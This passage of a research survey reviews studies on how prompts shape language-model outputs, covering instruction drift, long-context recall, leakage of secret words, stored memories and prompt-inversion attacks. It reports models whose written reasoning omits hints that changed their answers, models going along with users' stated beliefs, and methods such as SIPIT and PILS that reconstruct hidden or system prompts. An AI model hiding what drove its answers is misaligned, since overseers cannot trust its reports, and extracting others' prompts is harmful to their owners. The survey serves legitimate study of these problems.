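In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the number of instructions and the length of the conversation separately. They tested 14 models on conversations of four to ten user turns and checked whether the final answer met the format requirements from every turn. Conversation length had no detectable effect on how often models met a given requirement. Models met requirements from the opening message as often as those stated just before the final answer.

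This is good evidence that a distance of up to ten turns does little harm to current models. However, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had written all the earlier answers, so the tested models did not have to continue from their own mistakes. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) calls this separate problem attention pollution, in which earlier errors or distracting content affect later answers. In its example, a model told to begin every reply with the letter "o" does so in its first reply but not in the next two. Each reply that breaks the rule gives the model an example to imitate.

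### Fifty turns

In longer conversations, adherence does decline. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, collected instructions from real chats, such as using no pronouns or writing as if to a child. They removed those that models usually follow without being told, which makes adherence a better measure of influence here than in most tests. They then simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns with each of 11 models, and another model judged every answer. The table shows how far the share of fully compliant answers fell between the first and last turns:

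| Instructions | Average of all models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the start | 26% | 11–12% |
| Three, from the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at first, then two more added | 63% | 40% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

The 63% is partly due to the two extra instructions, but Canaverde and colleagues found that timing also mattered. With three instructions in force, models did worse when the instructions had arrived one at a time than when all three had been there from the start. Dilution should have the opposite effect, because the added instructions are more recent. Perhaps the answers written before an instruction arrived serve as examples of ignoring it.

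When a new instruction replaced the old one, adherence returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. It then tended to fall faster than it had after the first turn.

When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest text, which could include the instruction itself. This may account for some of the decline, but not for the results with random additions and replacements, where every active instruction was at most 15 turns old. Most of the models were fairly small or no longer recent, and Gemini's smaller losses suggest that stronger models decline less.

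Jia, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *One Battle After Another*, simulated a user who changes topics, returns to old ones and revises the instructions, but gives up after three failed answers in a row. Conversations with GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average, and it met every requirement in 14.1 of them. Gemini 3.0 Pro did so in 11.4 turns, and the weakest model in 3.9.

These failures tended to cluster. GPT-5 failed in 27% of its turns. If each turn had carried the same independent risk, three failures in a row would have taken about 68 turns on average, but they took 19. A requirement that a model can't meet may stay in force for several turns, and requirements also accumulate. Only 29% of GPT-5's failures were followed by a success, which was still the best rate of any model. The rule that ends each conversation after three failures in a row lowers this figure.

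### Rules a model can repeat but does not follow

When a model stops following a rule, the rule may still be available to it. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave a model a lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then asked questions that invited longer answers. They then split the conversation into two copies, asking the model to answer the next question in one and to state the rule in the other.

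In 88.6% of the failures, the model could state the rule it had just broken, so it hadn't simply lost the rule. But this doesn't show that the rule had much influence on the failed answer. Asking about the rule gives attention heads something to match, which they may mostly lack when the question is about an unrelated subject.

The seven models' average score hardly changed, from 90.9% after three turns to 90.0% after twelve. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, averaging 62.4% and losing 10 points between those turns, but it was the best model at format requirements in the tests by Xu and colleagues. A single benchmark is evidently a poor guide to how well a particular model will keep following a rule.

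### Repeating the instructions

The simplest remedy is to repeat the rules near the end. In *MMMT-IF*, according to Kutomanov, models followed an average of 22.3 percentage points more of the instructions when all of them were repeated at the end of the input. This fits the benefit Mittal found for single prompts.

Repetition probably does more than reduce dilution. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, repeating a 500-token prompt after 4,500 more tokens would raise its share of attention from 10% to 18%, counting both copies. But the second copy is also recent, so it would get more weight from attention heads that favor nearby text. In MMMT-IF, repetition also brought together rules that had been scattered over the conversation. The shop's three rules take up only a few tokens, so repeating them with every letter would add very little text. A developer with a system prompt of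 several thousand tokens might repeat only the rules that models tend to break.

### Facts missed in long inputs

Supplied data can also lose influence in a long prompt. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues asked models questions about collections of documents and varied where the relevant information appeared. Kutomanov recounts that accuracy was highest when the information was at the very beginning or end and noticeably lower when it was in the middle. The paper's title, *Lost in the Middle*, became the usual name for this U-shaped curve. Evenly spread attention can't explain the curve, since it would treat every position alike. A bias toward recent text could explain the high accuracy at the end, and heavy attention to the start of the text may contribute to the high accuracy at the beginning.

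Eliav tested recall in much longer inputs. A program generated facts about 8,780 imaginary star systems, guilds and creatures, which the models could not have learned in training. Five models from 2025 and 2026 received roughly 2,000 to 512,000 tokens of this material in one of four formats. Only Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash could take the two longest versions. Each length had 20 questions of each type, and each model answered every question three times.

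Up to about 64,000 tokens, every model recalled at least 98% of the facts it was asked for. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled 82–87% in three formats but only 38% in plain text. Claude Sonnet 5 recalled 85–97% at 256,000 tokens and 67–87% at 512,000, depending on the format. Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed at 90% or above throughout. No format was best for every model, and plain text was the worst for Claude Haiku but the best for Claude Sonnet at the greatest length.

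A second type of question contained a mistake. For example, a question might give the width of a star as 500,000 kilometers and ask whether that was right, when the text said 412,000. The models rarely accepted the false figure, at most 8.3% of the time in any condition. Instead, they increasingly declined to answer. The table shows how often they did so, in percent:

| Model | 2K tokens | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K |
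|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 70.4 | 89.6 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4 | 31.7 | 21.7 | 57.9 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 35.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8 | 12.5 | 36.2 | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8 | 8.8 | 15.4 | – | – |

The wording of the question evidently affected whether the model used the data. At 64,000 tokens, Claude Haiku refused 70% of the questions that contained a false figure but answered almost every direct question about the same kind of fact, so failure to find the fact can't fully explain these refusals.

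The third type of question asked for facts that were not in the text, and none of the 5,760 answers invented one. As Eliav notes, a model that declined every question would also get a perfect score, so the result means little for Claude Haiku at 128,000 tokens. It is more convincing for Gemini 3.5 Flash at 64,000 tokens, where it recalled nearly every fact and almost never refused to answer.

Because the questions differed from one length to the next, Eliav also asked the same 20 questions at every length. This showed that an apparent improvement by Gemini between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens came from easier questions, while the rise in refusals was real. But the repeated questions all concern facts from the shortest version of the text, which sits at the start of every longer version, so the results give little evidence about facts in the middle.

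Finding a fact by its name is also one of the easier tasks in a long text, because the question and the answer share a rare word. Kutomanov describes NoLiMa, a test that removes such shared words so the model has to connect the question to the fact by meaning. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half as well as on short inputs, and GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Newer models may do better.

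Similar facts can interfere with one another. Kutomanov also reports an experiment by Wang and Sun in which models read a stream of updates to several quantities and had to give the latest value of each. With the length held constant, Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when tracking two quantities, but was right less than 5% of the time when tracking 46. For the clerk with forty letters, the main risk may therefore be that the model gives Marsh another customer's deadline, rather than that it finds none.

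## Influence that was not asked for or is not acknowledged

Parts of a prompt can influence an answer even when the task gives them no role. If a clerk leaves Marsh's letter in the conversation and asks for a short poem for the staff newsletter, the poem may well be about a tree because the letter mentions one.

### Semantic leakage

Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, named this effect semantic leakage. They define it as an influence from the meaning of words in the prompt that is stronger than one would expect in natural text. For example, GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". In other completions, a man who likes koalas had eucalyptus leaves as his favorite food, and a doctor's favorite song was "Stayin' Alive". The literal meaning of an idiom can also leak, as when a woman who got cold feet before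 a speech stayed at home the next day with a hurt ankle.

To measure the effect, Gonen and colleagues paired each prompt with a control that lacks the concept, such as "His favorite food is" without the sentence about koalas. A program checked which of the two answers was closer in meaning to "koalas". A pair scores 1 if the answer to the full prompt is closer, 0 if the control answer is closer and 0.5 for a tie. The leak rate is the average score. If mentioning koalas had no effect, each answer would be closer about half the time, so the leak rate would be about 50%.

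Leak rates for 13 models on 109 prompts ranged from 61% to 86%, depending on the model and the similarity measure. Two people who compared one Llama 3 model's answers by hand got a rate of 67%, a little below the automatic figures of 71–77%.

If a share $s$ of the answers leak and the rest are coin tosses, the leak rate is $s + (1-s)/2$, so a leak rate of 77% means that only 54% of answers leak. The measure also gives a barely noticeable shift the same score as an obvious one, such as a meal of eucalyptus leaves.

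Leakage may occur because the model builds a profile of the person, in which a love of yellow might be a clue to his career. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this in *Guilt by Association* by giving the trait to someone else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". Leakage barely changed. It stayed well above 50% in all nine models, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person.

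Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with gender stereotypes. They told models that someone had walked past a place such as a flower shop or a cosmetics store, then asked for the person's likely gender. For concepts associated with women, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over all concepts, walking past a place had 73% of the effect of shopping there or otherwise taking part.

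The models may have learned this from ordinary writing, where neighboring sentences are usually related. A text that mentions koalas, for example, is more likely than most to mention eucalyptus, even if it mentions them only because someone likes them. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) notes that leakage could be seen as helping to keep a text coherent, and that it need not make an answer wrong or harmful.

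### A secret word

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested whether models can avoid leaking a secret when told to. They put one of 15 secret words, such as "violin", "patience" or "invoice", in the system prompt with an instruction not to mention or hint at it. The user message asked for a short story on any subject. A second model, normally a copy of the one that wrote the stories, then read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one written with a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some models tend to pick whichever story comes first, so Holtzman and West showed every pair in both orders.

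They then repeated the test with a stronger instruction to avoid any theme, image or word associated with the secret. In a separate test, the second model read one story and had up to 20 attempts to name the word. The first two columns of figures show how often the second model chose the right story, and the last shows how often it named the word under the weaker instruction:

| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations | Word named, out of 30 |
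|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 |

The secret word never appeared in any story. But when the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. When it was "violin", Claude Sonnet described a slender stringed instrument and its bow.

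The clues are in the text itself, and finding them doesn't depend on a model recognizing its own habits. Claude Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their secrets 87% of the time, more often than DeepSeek did.

The exact percentages are less certain than the significance tests imply, because the tests treat all 420 comparisons per model as independent. That number matches the 105 possible pairs of 15 stories, each tested with either word and in either order, so one revealing story affects many comparisons. The results also depend on the words used. With 15 nouns drawn at random from a frequency list, the four models that had scored above 70% scored between 60% and 70%.

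### Why a score below 50% reveals the secret

A judge that learned nothing from the stories would be right about half the time. When GPT-5.4 tried to avoid all associations, the judge was right only 8.8% of the time, so reversing its choices would give the right answer 91.2% of the time. If both stories are equally likely to be the right one, a judge that is right with probability $p$ provides $1 - H(p)$ bits per comparison, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. This is 0 bits at 50%, 0.26 bits at 79.3% and 0.57 bits at 8.8%. By this measure, GPT-5.4 revealed more than twice as much about its secret while trying to avoid it as Llama 4 did under the weaker instruction.

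The scores fall below 50% because the models overcorrect. When the secret word was "patience", Claude Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds off in his car. That seems to fit "patience" worse than almost any other story would, so the judge picks the other story.

A reader can reverse the judge's choices only if they know that the model was avoiding its secret. Holtzman and West also told the judge to look for conspicuous absences. This raised its score to 59.5% for Claude Opus and 69.8% for Grok 4, but the other four models stayed below 50%. Avoidance did make the word itself much harder to name. The second model named it in 2 of 210 attempts, compared with 45 of 210 under the weaker instruction.

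Several stories from the same model can reveal more about a secret word than a single story can. When told to avoid all associations with the secret word, Claude Sonnet set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, even for secrets such as "copper". But it set the story whose secret was "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room.

### What changes the amount of leakage

Telling the models to keep the word secret reduced leakage for most of them. When the system prompt stated the word without asking for secrecy, the judge was right 97–100% of the time for four of the five models tested. Claude Opus was the exception, at 78% with or without the instruction. Moving the secret and the instruction from the system prompt to the user message increased leakage in all five models, for example from 78% to 94% for DeepSeek and from 42% to 56% for GPT-5.4.

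Leakage also depended on the task. Only Llama 4 clearly leaked in five-paragraph essays, at 71%. For short jokes, the judge scored between 46% and 55%, because several models told much the same joke whatever the secret was. For 11 of the 15 secret words, Claude Opus joked that atoms can't be trusted because they make up everything.

For the other four words, and whenever it had no secret, Claude Opus told a joke about a library. The atom joke was a sign that the system prompt contained a secret word, but the judge could not have known this. A score near 50% shows only that this judge found no clue, and someone who had seen many of the model's jokes might still find one.

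Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, but one with 70 billion scored 84%. Among the Gemma 3 models, the one with 4 billion parameters scored 59%, and those with 12 and 27 billion scored 83–84%. If each model judged its own stories, as in the main test, some of this difference may arise because small models are worse at detecting leakage.

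Holtzman and West also gave the models a decoy, a second word to concentrate on instead of the secret. For Llama 4, this lowered the score for the real secret to 51%, while the judge matched the decoy 71% of the time. DeepSeek and Claude Opus shifted part of the way, and Claude Sonnet hardly at all. In 75 trials, the second model named the real secret 12 times and the decoy 9 times, but never both. Holtzman and West take this as a sign that a story follows one concept or the other, but the evidence is weak, because even if the two were independent, both would have come up in only one or two of the 75 trials.

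### Telling a model not to mention something

An instruction not to mention something has to name it. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, argue that this can backfire, as it does when people try not to think of a white bear. They gave nine open-weight models prompts of the form "do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the probability of X as the next word. In most models, X was more probable shortly after the instruction than after a long stretch of other text, with GPT-OSS-20B as the main exception. Disabling attention heads one at a time suggested that 15 to 20 of them, mostly in the middle layers, caused most of the effect.

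But almost any word is more likely to appear soon after it has been mentioned than long after, partly because of induction heads. To show that the ban itself backfires, a study would have to compare a prompt that forbids X with one that mentions X without forbidding it.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to write descriptions, for example of an arctic environment. They told the model to include a concept, told it not to mention the concept, or left the concept out of the prompt. The model named the concept 48% of the time when told to include it, 10% when the prompt left it out, and never when told not to mention it. Yet descriptions written after the instruction not to mention the concept were slightly closer to it in meaning than those written when the prompt left it out. A probe of the model's internal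 state also detected the concept most clearly when the model was told to include it, less clearly when it was told not to mention it, and least clearly when the prompt left it out.

The ban therefore worked, but not as well as leaving the concept out of the prompt. A furniture shop that doesn't want its model to hint at a supplier's bankruptcy would do better to leave the bankruptcy out of the prompt than to tell the model not to mention it.

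Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found that models told to protect a number systematically avoid it in unrelated text, which shifts their ordinary output. Across eight models, avoidance and leakage had a rank correlation of 0.95. With Claude Opus 4.6, a long confidentiality policy caused far more leakage than a single short line. The effect depends on an instruction that singles out a particular value, since a general request to be discreet gives the model nothing specific to avoid.

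### Three explanations

Holtzman and West suggest that secrets are hard for a model to keep because it has to attend to a word to avoid it, and the same internal representation then affects its other choices. The probe results of Ramnauth and Scassellati fit this idea, but they are correlational. Many of the probe scores also average over the whole text, apparently including the prompt, so the probes may partly be detecting the forbidden words in the prompt. A stronger test would remove the concept from the model's internal state during writing and check whether the concept still leaks into the story.

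A second explanation is that models aren't random enough. A story requires many arbitrary choices, such as a setting and a profession for the main character, and choices made at random would reveal nothing about the secret. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that models after instruction tuning and similar training do worse than base models at tasks that require unpredictability. For example, they favor 7 when asked for a random number. When a model's choices have little randomness, the secret may determine them.

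The stock jokes seem to contradict this, since there the lack of randomness prevented leakage. The formula for mutual information shows how both can be true:

$$I(\text{secret}; \text{text}) = H(\text{text}) - H(\text{text} \mid \text{secret})$$

The first term is how much the texts vary overall, and the second is how much they vary when the secret stays the same. If a model always tells the same joke, both terms are zero and nothing leaks. If its stories vary from secret to secret but hardly at all for the same secret, the second term is much smaller than the first, and a lot leaks. Low randomness therefore causes leakage only where the output still responds to the prompt. Gonen and colleagues give this explanation some support. They found that Llama models generally leaked more at lower temperatures, although GPT models showed no clear trend.

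Gonen and colleagues propose a third explanation, that instruction tuning rewards specific answers over generic ones. "School bus driver" sounds more informative than "teacher", and the prompt is a convenient source of detail. In their tests, the instruction-tuned Llama models leaked more than their base versions, and the difference was significant in all but one pair. Fairoze and colleagues also found that leakage grew over successive training stages of an OLMo model. But the same training makes models less random, so these results fit the second explanation equally well. Comparing base and tuned models whose answers vary equally could help distinguish the two explanations.

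In *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025) studied how emotional tone leaks from a prompt into the output. A small Llama model given the sentence "She received an angry phone call" before one about a painting wrote that the painting reveals a dark secret about her husband's past. Within a family of models, this kind of leakage decreased with size while the secret-word kind increased, so one cause is unlikely to explain every kind of leakage. According to the paper's abstract, instructions can't reduce emotional leakage, but the introduction lists as a finding that they can.

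### Stored memories

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store facts about their users and, as far as outsiders can tell, usually add them to the system prompt of later conversations. Most of these facts are irrelevant to any given question. For example, an assistant that has stored the fact that a user had difficult school years might bring this up when the user asks about back pain.

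Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested 18 models on 200 requests of this type. Each request came with about ten stored memories, some from an unrelated part of the user's life. A model judge rated how much the irrelevant memories had distorted the answer. The median failure rate was 53%, and rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a Qwen3 reasoning model.

These rates don't measure how often this happens in everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find combinations that cause failures. They also ran each request three times and counted it as failed if any answer failed. If every answer had the same independent chance of failing, a rate of 53% would correspond to 22% per answer, since $1 - 0.78^3 \approx 0.53$. The actual rate per answer is probably higher, because some requests are more likely than others to cause failures. Replacing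 the memories with those from other test cases reduced failures by a factor of 2 to 12, so most failures depended on the particular memories.

A second set of 200 requests had objective answers, but the stored memories contained the user's beliefs or claims about themselves. The median failure rate was about 97%, as models went along with the user instead of answering objectively.

Filtering memories keeps irrelevant ones out of answers, but it can also lead a model to underuse relevant ones. When Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only memories that closely resembled the request, irrelevant intrusions fell from 50% to 0%, but the share of answers that failed to make full use of relevant memories rose from 20% to 97%. Using a separate model to select the memories gave a better balance. Intrusions fell to 31%, and failures to make full use of relevant memories rose from 19% to 27%. A model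 can also avoid most failures of both kinds without a filter. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 18% of the requests that tested for intrusions and 2% of those that called for a memory.

### Hints that the stated reasons leave out

Users can often spot an irrelevant memory in an answer, but they have more trouble noticing that part of the prompt changed a decision when the model gives other reasons for it.

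Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether models acknowledge cues that change their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". When the cue made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the cue's effect. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the corresponding model without reasoning training. When black squares marked the suggested answer instead, the study's three reasoning models acknowledged them 17–35% of the time. When a user objected and asked "Are you sure?", almost no model gave this as its reason for switching.

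Training may encourage such omissions. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score the responses, as a stand-in for the models that developers use to rate answers in training, and it gave higher scores to explanations that left out the cue. A rater who doesn't know that the cue changed the answer may see a mention of it as a flaw.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and six kinds of hint. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of them, depending on the model. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, while a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and others had found 39% for the same model and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The higher rate for DeepSeek-R1 doesn't show that models became more likely to acknowledge hints, because Young used more explicit hints and broader criteria for acknowledgment, and the model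 itself may have changed.

A hint mentioned in a model's reasoning can be missing from the answer the user sees. Using a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in the final answer only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though a short answer to a multiple-choice question may have no room to discuss hints. Either way, a user who can't see the reasoning would usually not learn that the hint affected the answer.

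Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false, since no short text can list everything that affected an answer. As evidence, they had models write many explanations for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it reached about 90% for a small Gemma model but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. With black squares or a hint in the question's metadata, writing more explanations made little difference.

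A 90% chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is less impressive than it sounds, because a user normally reads only one explanation. If the attempts are independent, a 13% chance of a mention in each is enough to produce that figure. A stronger part of their argument is that an unmentioned hint can act through the written reasoning, for example by leading the model to list only the evidence for the suggested answer. The reasoning then does contribute to the answer, but a reader can't tell why it is one-sided.

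Outside such tests, nobody knows in advance which part of a prompt might have an unacknowledged influence. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for factors that change a model's decisions but are missing from its stated reasons. In one case, adding a sentence about an applicant's religious affiliation changed Claude Sonnet 4's loan decision, although the financial details were identical.

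## Reconstructing the prompt from the output

Someone who hasn't seen a prompt can try to work it out from what the model produced, which researchers call language model inversion. How much they can recover depends on what they can see. A model's hidden states can reveal a short prompt exactly. In one test, researchers used next-token probabilities to recover about half the prompts word for word. The text of an answer usually shows what the prompt was about, but much less often how it was worded.

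### Different prompts, different hidden states

Some of a model's calculations discard information. For example, models rescale their vectors to a standard size, so vectors of different lengths can come out the same. One might therefore expect two different prompts to end up in the same hidden state now and then. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. If $r(s)$ is the hidden state at the last position after the last layer, then for any two prompts $s$ and $s'$

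$$s \neq s' \implies r(s) \neq r(s')$$

with probability 1. A function with this property is called injective. The probability refers to the random values that the model's parameters have before training. The proof has three steps:

1. For two given prompts, the squared distance between their last states is a very smooth function of the parameters, of a kind called real-analytic. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
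2. For any two prompts, some choice of parameters gives different states. One attention head could put nearly all its weight on the first token where the prompts differ, for instance. The distance is therefore not zero everywhere, and random starting values have no chance of landing exactly on the curve.
3. A training step can stretch or bend a region of parameter values, but it can't flatten the region onto the curve. Training for any finite number of steps therefore doesn't create collisions.

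The theorem assumes smooth components, training by ordinary gradient descent with small steps, and unlimited numerical precision. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same vector. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to every layer but notes that the proof doesn't cover some common training practices, such as clipping large updates and calculating at low precision.

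With limited precision, some different prompts must produce the same last state. If that state consists of 4,096 numbers stored in 16 bits each, it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ different values, while a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $2^{67{,}900}$ prompts of 4,000 tokens. Nearly all of those prompts would be gibberish, however, so we can infer little from this about ordinary text.

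Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in six models and model families, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and program code, and compared the last states of all roughly 5 billion pairs. No pair was closer than their threshold of $10^{-6}$. Even in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart. They then took the ten prompts with the most similar states, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions among the resulting pairs (about 343 billion for Gemma 3 1B).

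Rounding the model's parameters to 4 bits didn't produce any collisions either. Von Strauss ran a harsher test by rounding the states themselves, and found no collisions at 8 bits but a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

These results are compatible with Xiang's finding that a prompt's effect on the hidden states shrinks as more text follows. An effect can shrink to a thousandth of its original size without reaching zero, though rounding is then more likely to erase it.

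### Recovering the input token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues also developed SIPIT, an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from hidden states. It requires the model and the states at every position in one layer. Users of a chat service never see these states, but when several computers run a model together, they pass the states to one another.

SIPIT works because the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. It tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the observed state, keeps that token, and moves on to the second position. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes at most a million trials. With only the last state, the same kind of search would have to cover $50{,}000^{20}$ possible prompts, or about $10^{94}$. The last state may identify the prompt uniquely, but Nikolaou and colleagues have no efficient way to recover the prompt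 from it.

In a test on GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly, including some made of random tokens. It averaged 28 seconds per prompt by using gradients to choose which tokens to try first, whereas trying tokens in random order took 65 minutes. SIPIT also recovered every ten-token prompt from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with parameters rounded to 4 bits.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a slower method that adjusts a vector freely and converts it to a real token only at the end. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer, and 97.5% when they doubled the number of steps and raised the limit on nearby tokens checked from 2,000 to 10,000. Most of the errors were common function words, whose vectors lie close together. SIPIT made no errors on the 100 prompts used for comparison,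 so the hidden states did contain the information that the slower method missed.

### Reading the probabilities

In September 2026, Hu, Koyejo and Potts extended the theorem from hidden states to next-token distributions in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. To do this, they only had to show that some choice of parameters gives two prompts different distributions as well as different states. The rest of the proof and its assumptions about precision carry over.

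In 2023, Morris and colleagues replaced one word in each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym and measured how this changed the next-token distribution later in the text. The change in the probabilities of likely tokens shrank toward zero with distance from the replaced word, but small differences remained in the probabilities of very unlikely ones.

They then trained T5, a small language model, to reconstruct instructions from such traces. They collected 2.33 million instructions and recorded the distribution that Llama 2 7B computed after each one, a list of 32,000 probabilities. They cut each list into 42 pieces and fed these to T5 as a sequence. On instructions it hadn't seen, T5 got 27% exactly right. Its token F1 was 78, on a scale from 0 (the guess and the prompt share no tokens) to 100 (they contain the same tokens).

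For the chat version of Llama 2, the method recovered 23% of prompts exactly, with a token F1 of 76. A comparison model given the text of one answer recovered none exactly, but its token F1 was 65. Much of a prompt's vocabulary is evidently easy to guess from a single answer.

### PILS

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, improved on this by using the probabilities from several steps of the answer. Feeding 32,000 numbers per step to the inverter (the model that reconstructs the prompt) would be unwieldy, but most of those numbers are redundant. A model computes its logits by multiplying the last hidden state $h$ by a fixed table with one row $w_i$ for each token. The difference between the log-probabilities of tokens $i$ and $k$ is therefore

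$$\log p_i - \log p_k = (w_i - w_k) \cdot h$$

In Llama 2 7B, $h$ consists of 4,096 numbers. Comparing 4,096 tokens with one reference token gives 4,096 equations for those unknowns, which is normally enough to determine $h$ and therefore the other roughly 28,000 probabilities. Nazir and colleagues use 100 extra tokens because some of the equations nearly repeat one another. Their method, PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences), passes the shortened lists to another T5 model.

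*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) introduced output2prompt, the best earlier method on some tests. It uses only the text of ordinary answers. The table shows the percentage of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each method recovered exactly. The inverters were trained on general instructions but not on the collections of code prompts and assistant requests.

| Method | General instructions | Code prompts | Assistant requests |
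|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, probabilities from one step | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| output2prompt, text only | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| PILS, 1 step | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| PILS, 16 steps | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| PILS, 32 steps, trained on 16 | 45.4 | 56.7 | 9.9 |
| PILS, 64 steps, trained on 32 | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

The paper reports a rise from 17% to 60% on code prompts, but the 17% comes from a method that uses only text, while the 60% comes from PILS, which uses probabilities. The best earlier method that used probabilities reached 8%. The gain also depends heavily on the kind of prompt, since PILS recovered only 13% of the assistant requests.

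Most of the improvement came from reading more steps. According to the theorem, the first distribution already identifies the prompt, at least when the probabilities are exact. Later steps help because they make the same information easier to read. As the model writes its answer, it echoes or rewords parts of the prompt, which raises the probabilities of related tokens. In one case, the inverter recovered the word "afraid" from the prompt after the model had written "fear".

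System prompts were much harder to recover. On two collections of them, PILS had a token F1 of 38 and 34, compared with 89 for general instructions. Nazir and colleagues think this is because training discourages models from revealing system prompts. PILS also works less well on models it wasn't trained for. When the researchers applied an inverter trained on Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B, its token F1 on general instructions was 38, while output2prompt reached 61. Clues in an answer's wording seem to carry over between models better than clues in the probabilities.

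### How two prompts become one answer

It may seem contradictory that a model can preserve its whole prompt internally and still write text that reveals little of it. The distinctions disappear when the software picks a token. Suppose a model has Marsh's letter and one of two questions about it, and can answer only "Yes" or "No". The numbers are invented:

| | "Did the desk arrive damaged?" | "Does she want a new leg?" |
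|---|---|---|
| Start of the last hidden state | 0.312, −1.204, … | 0.287, −1.171, … |
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Probability of "No" | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Most likely answer | Yes | Yes |

Someone with the model and either the hidden state or the probabilities could tell which question was asked, but the answer "Yes" alone is almost no help. If both questions seemed equally likely beforehand, seeing "Yes" raises the probability of the first only from 50% to 0.97/(0.97 + 0.94), or 50.8%, by Bayes' rule.

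In terms of mutual information,

$$H(\text{prompt}) = I(\text{prompt}; \text{states}) = I(\text{prompt}; \text{probabilities}) \ge I(\text{prompt}; \text{text})$$

The two equalities follow from injectivity and hold for exact numbers. The inequality holds because the software samples the text from the probabilities. Sampling can't add information about the prompt but can lose a great deal of it, and in this example it loses almost all of it. The traces that Morris and colleagues found in very unlikely tokens are especially easy to lose, because the software almost never picks those tokens.

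Asking again can bring some of the information back. If $s^*$ is the true prompt and $s$ is another candidate, each new answer $y$ favors the true one by an average of

$$D = \sum_y p(y \mid s^*) \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid s^*)}{p(y \mid s)}$$

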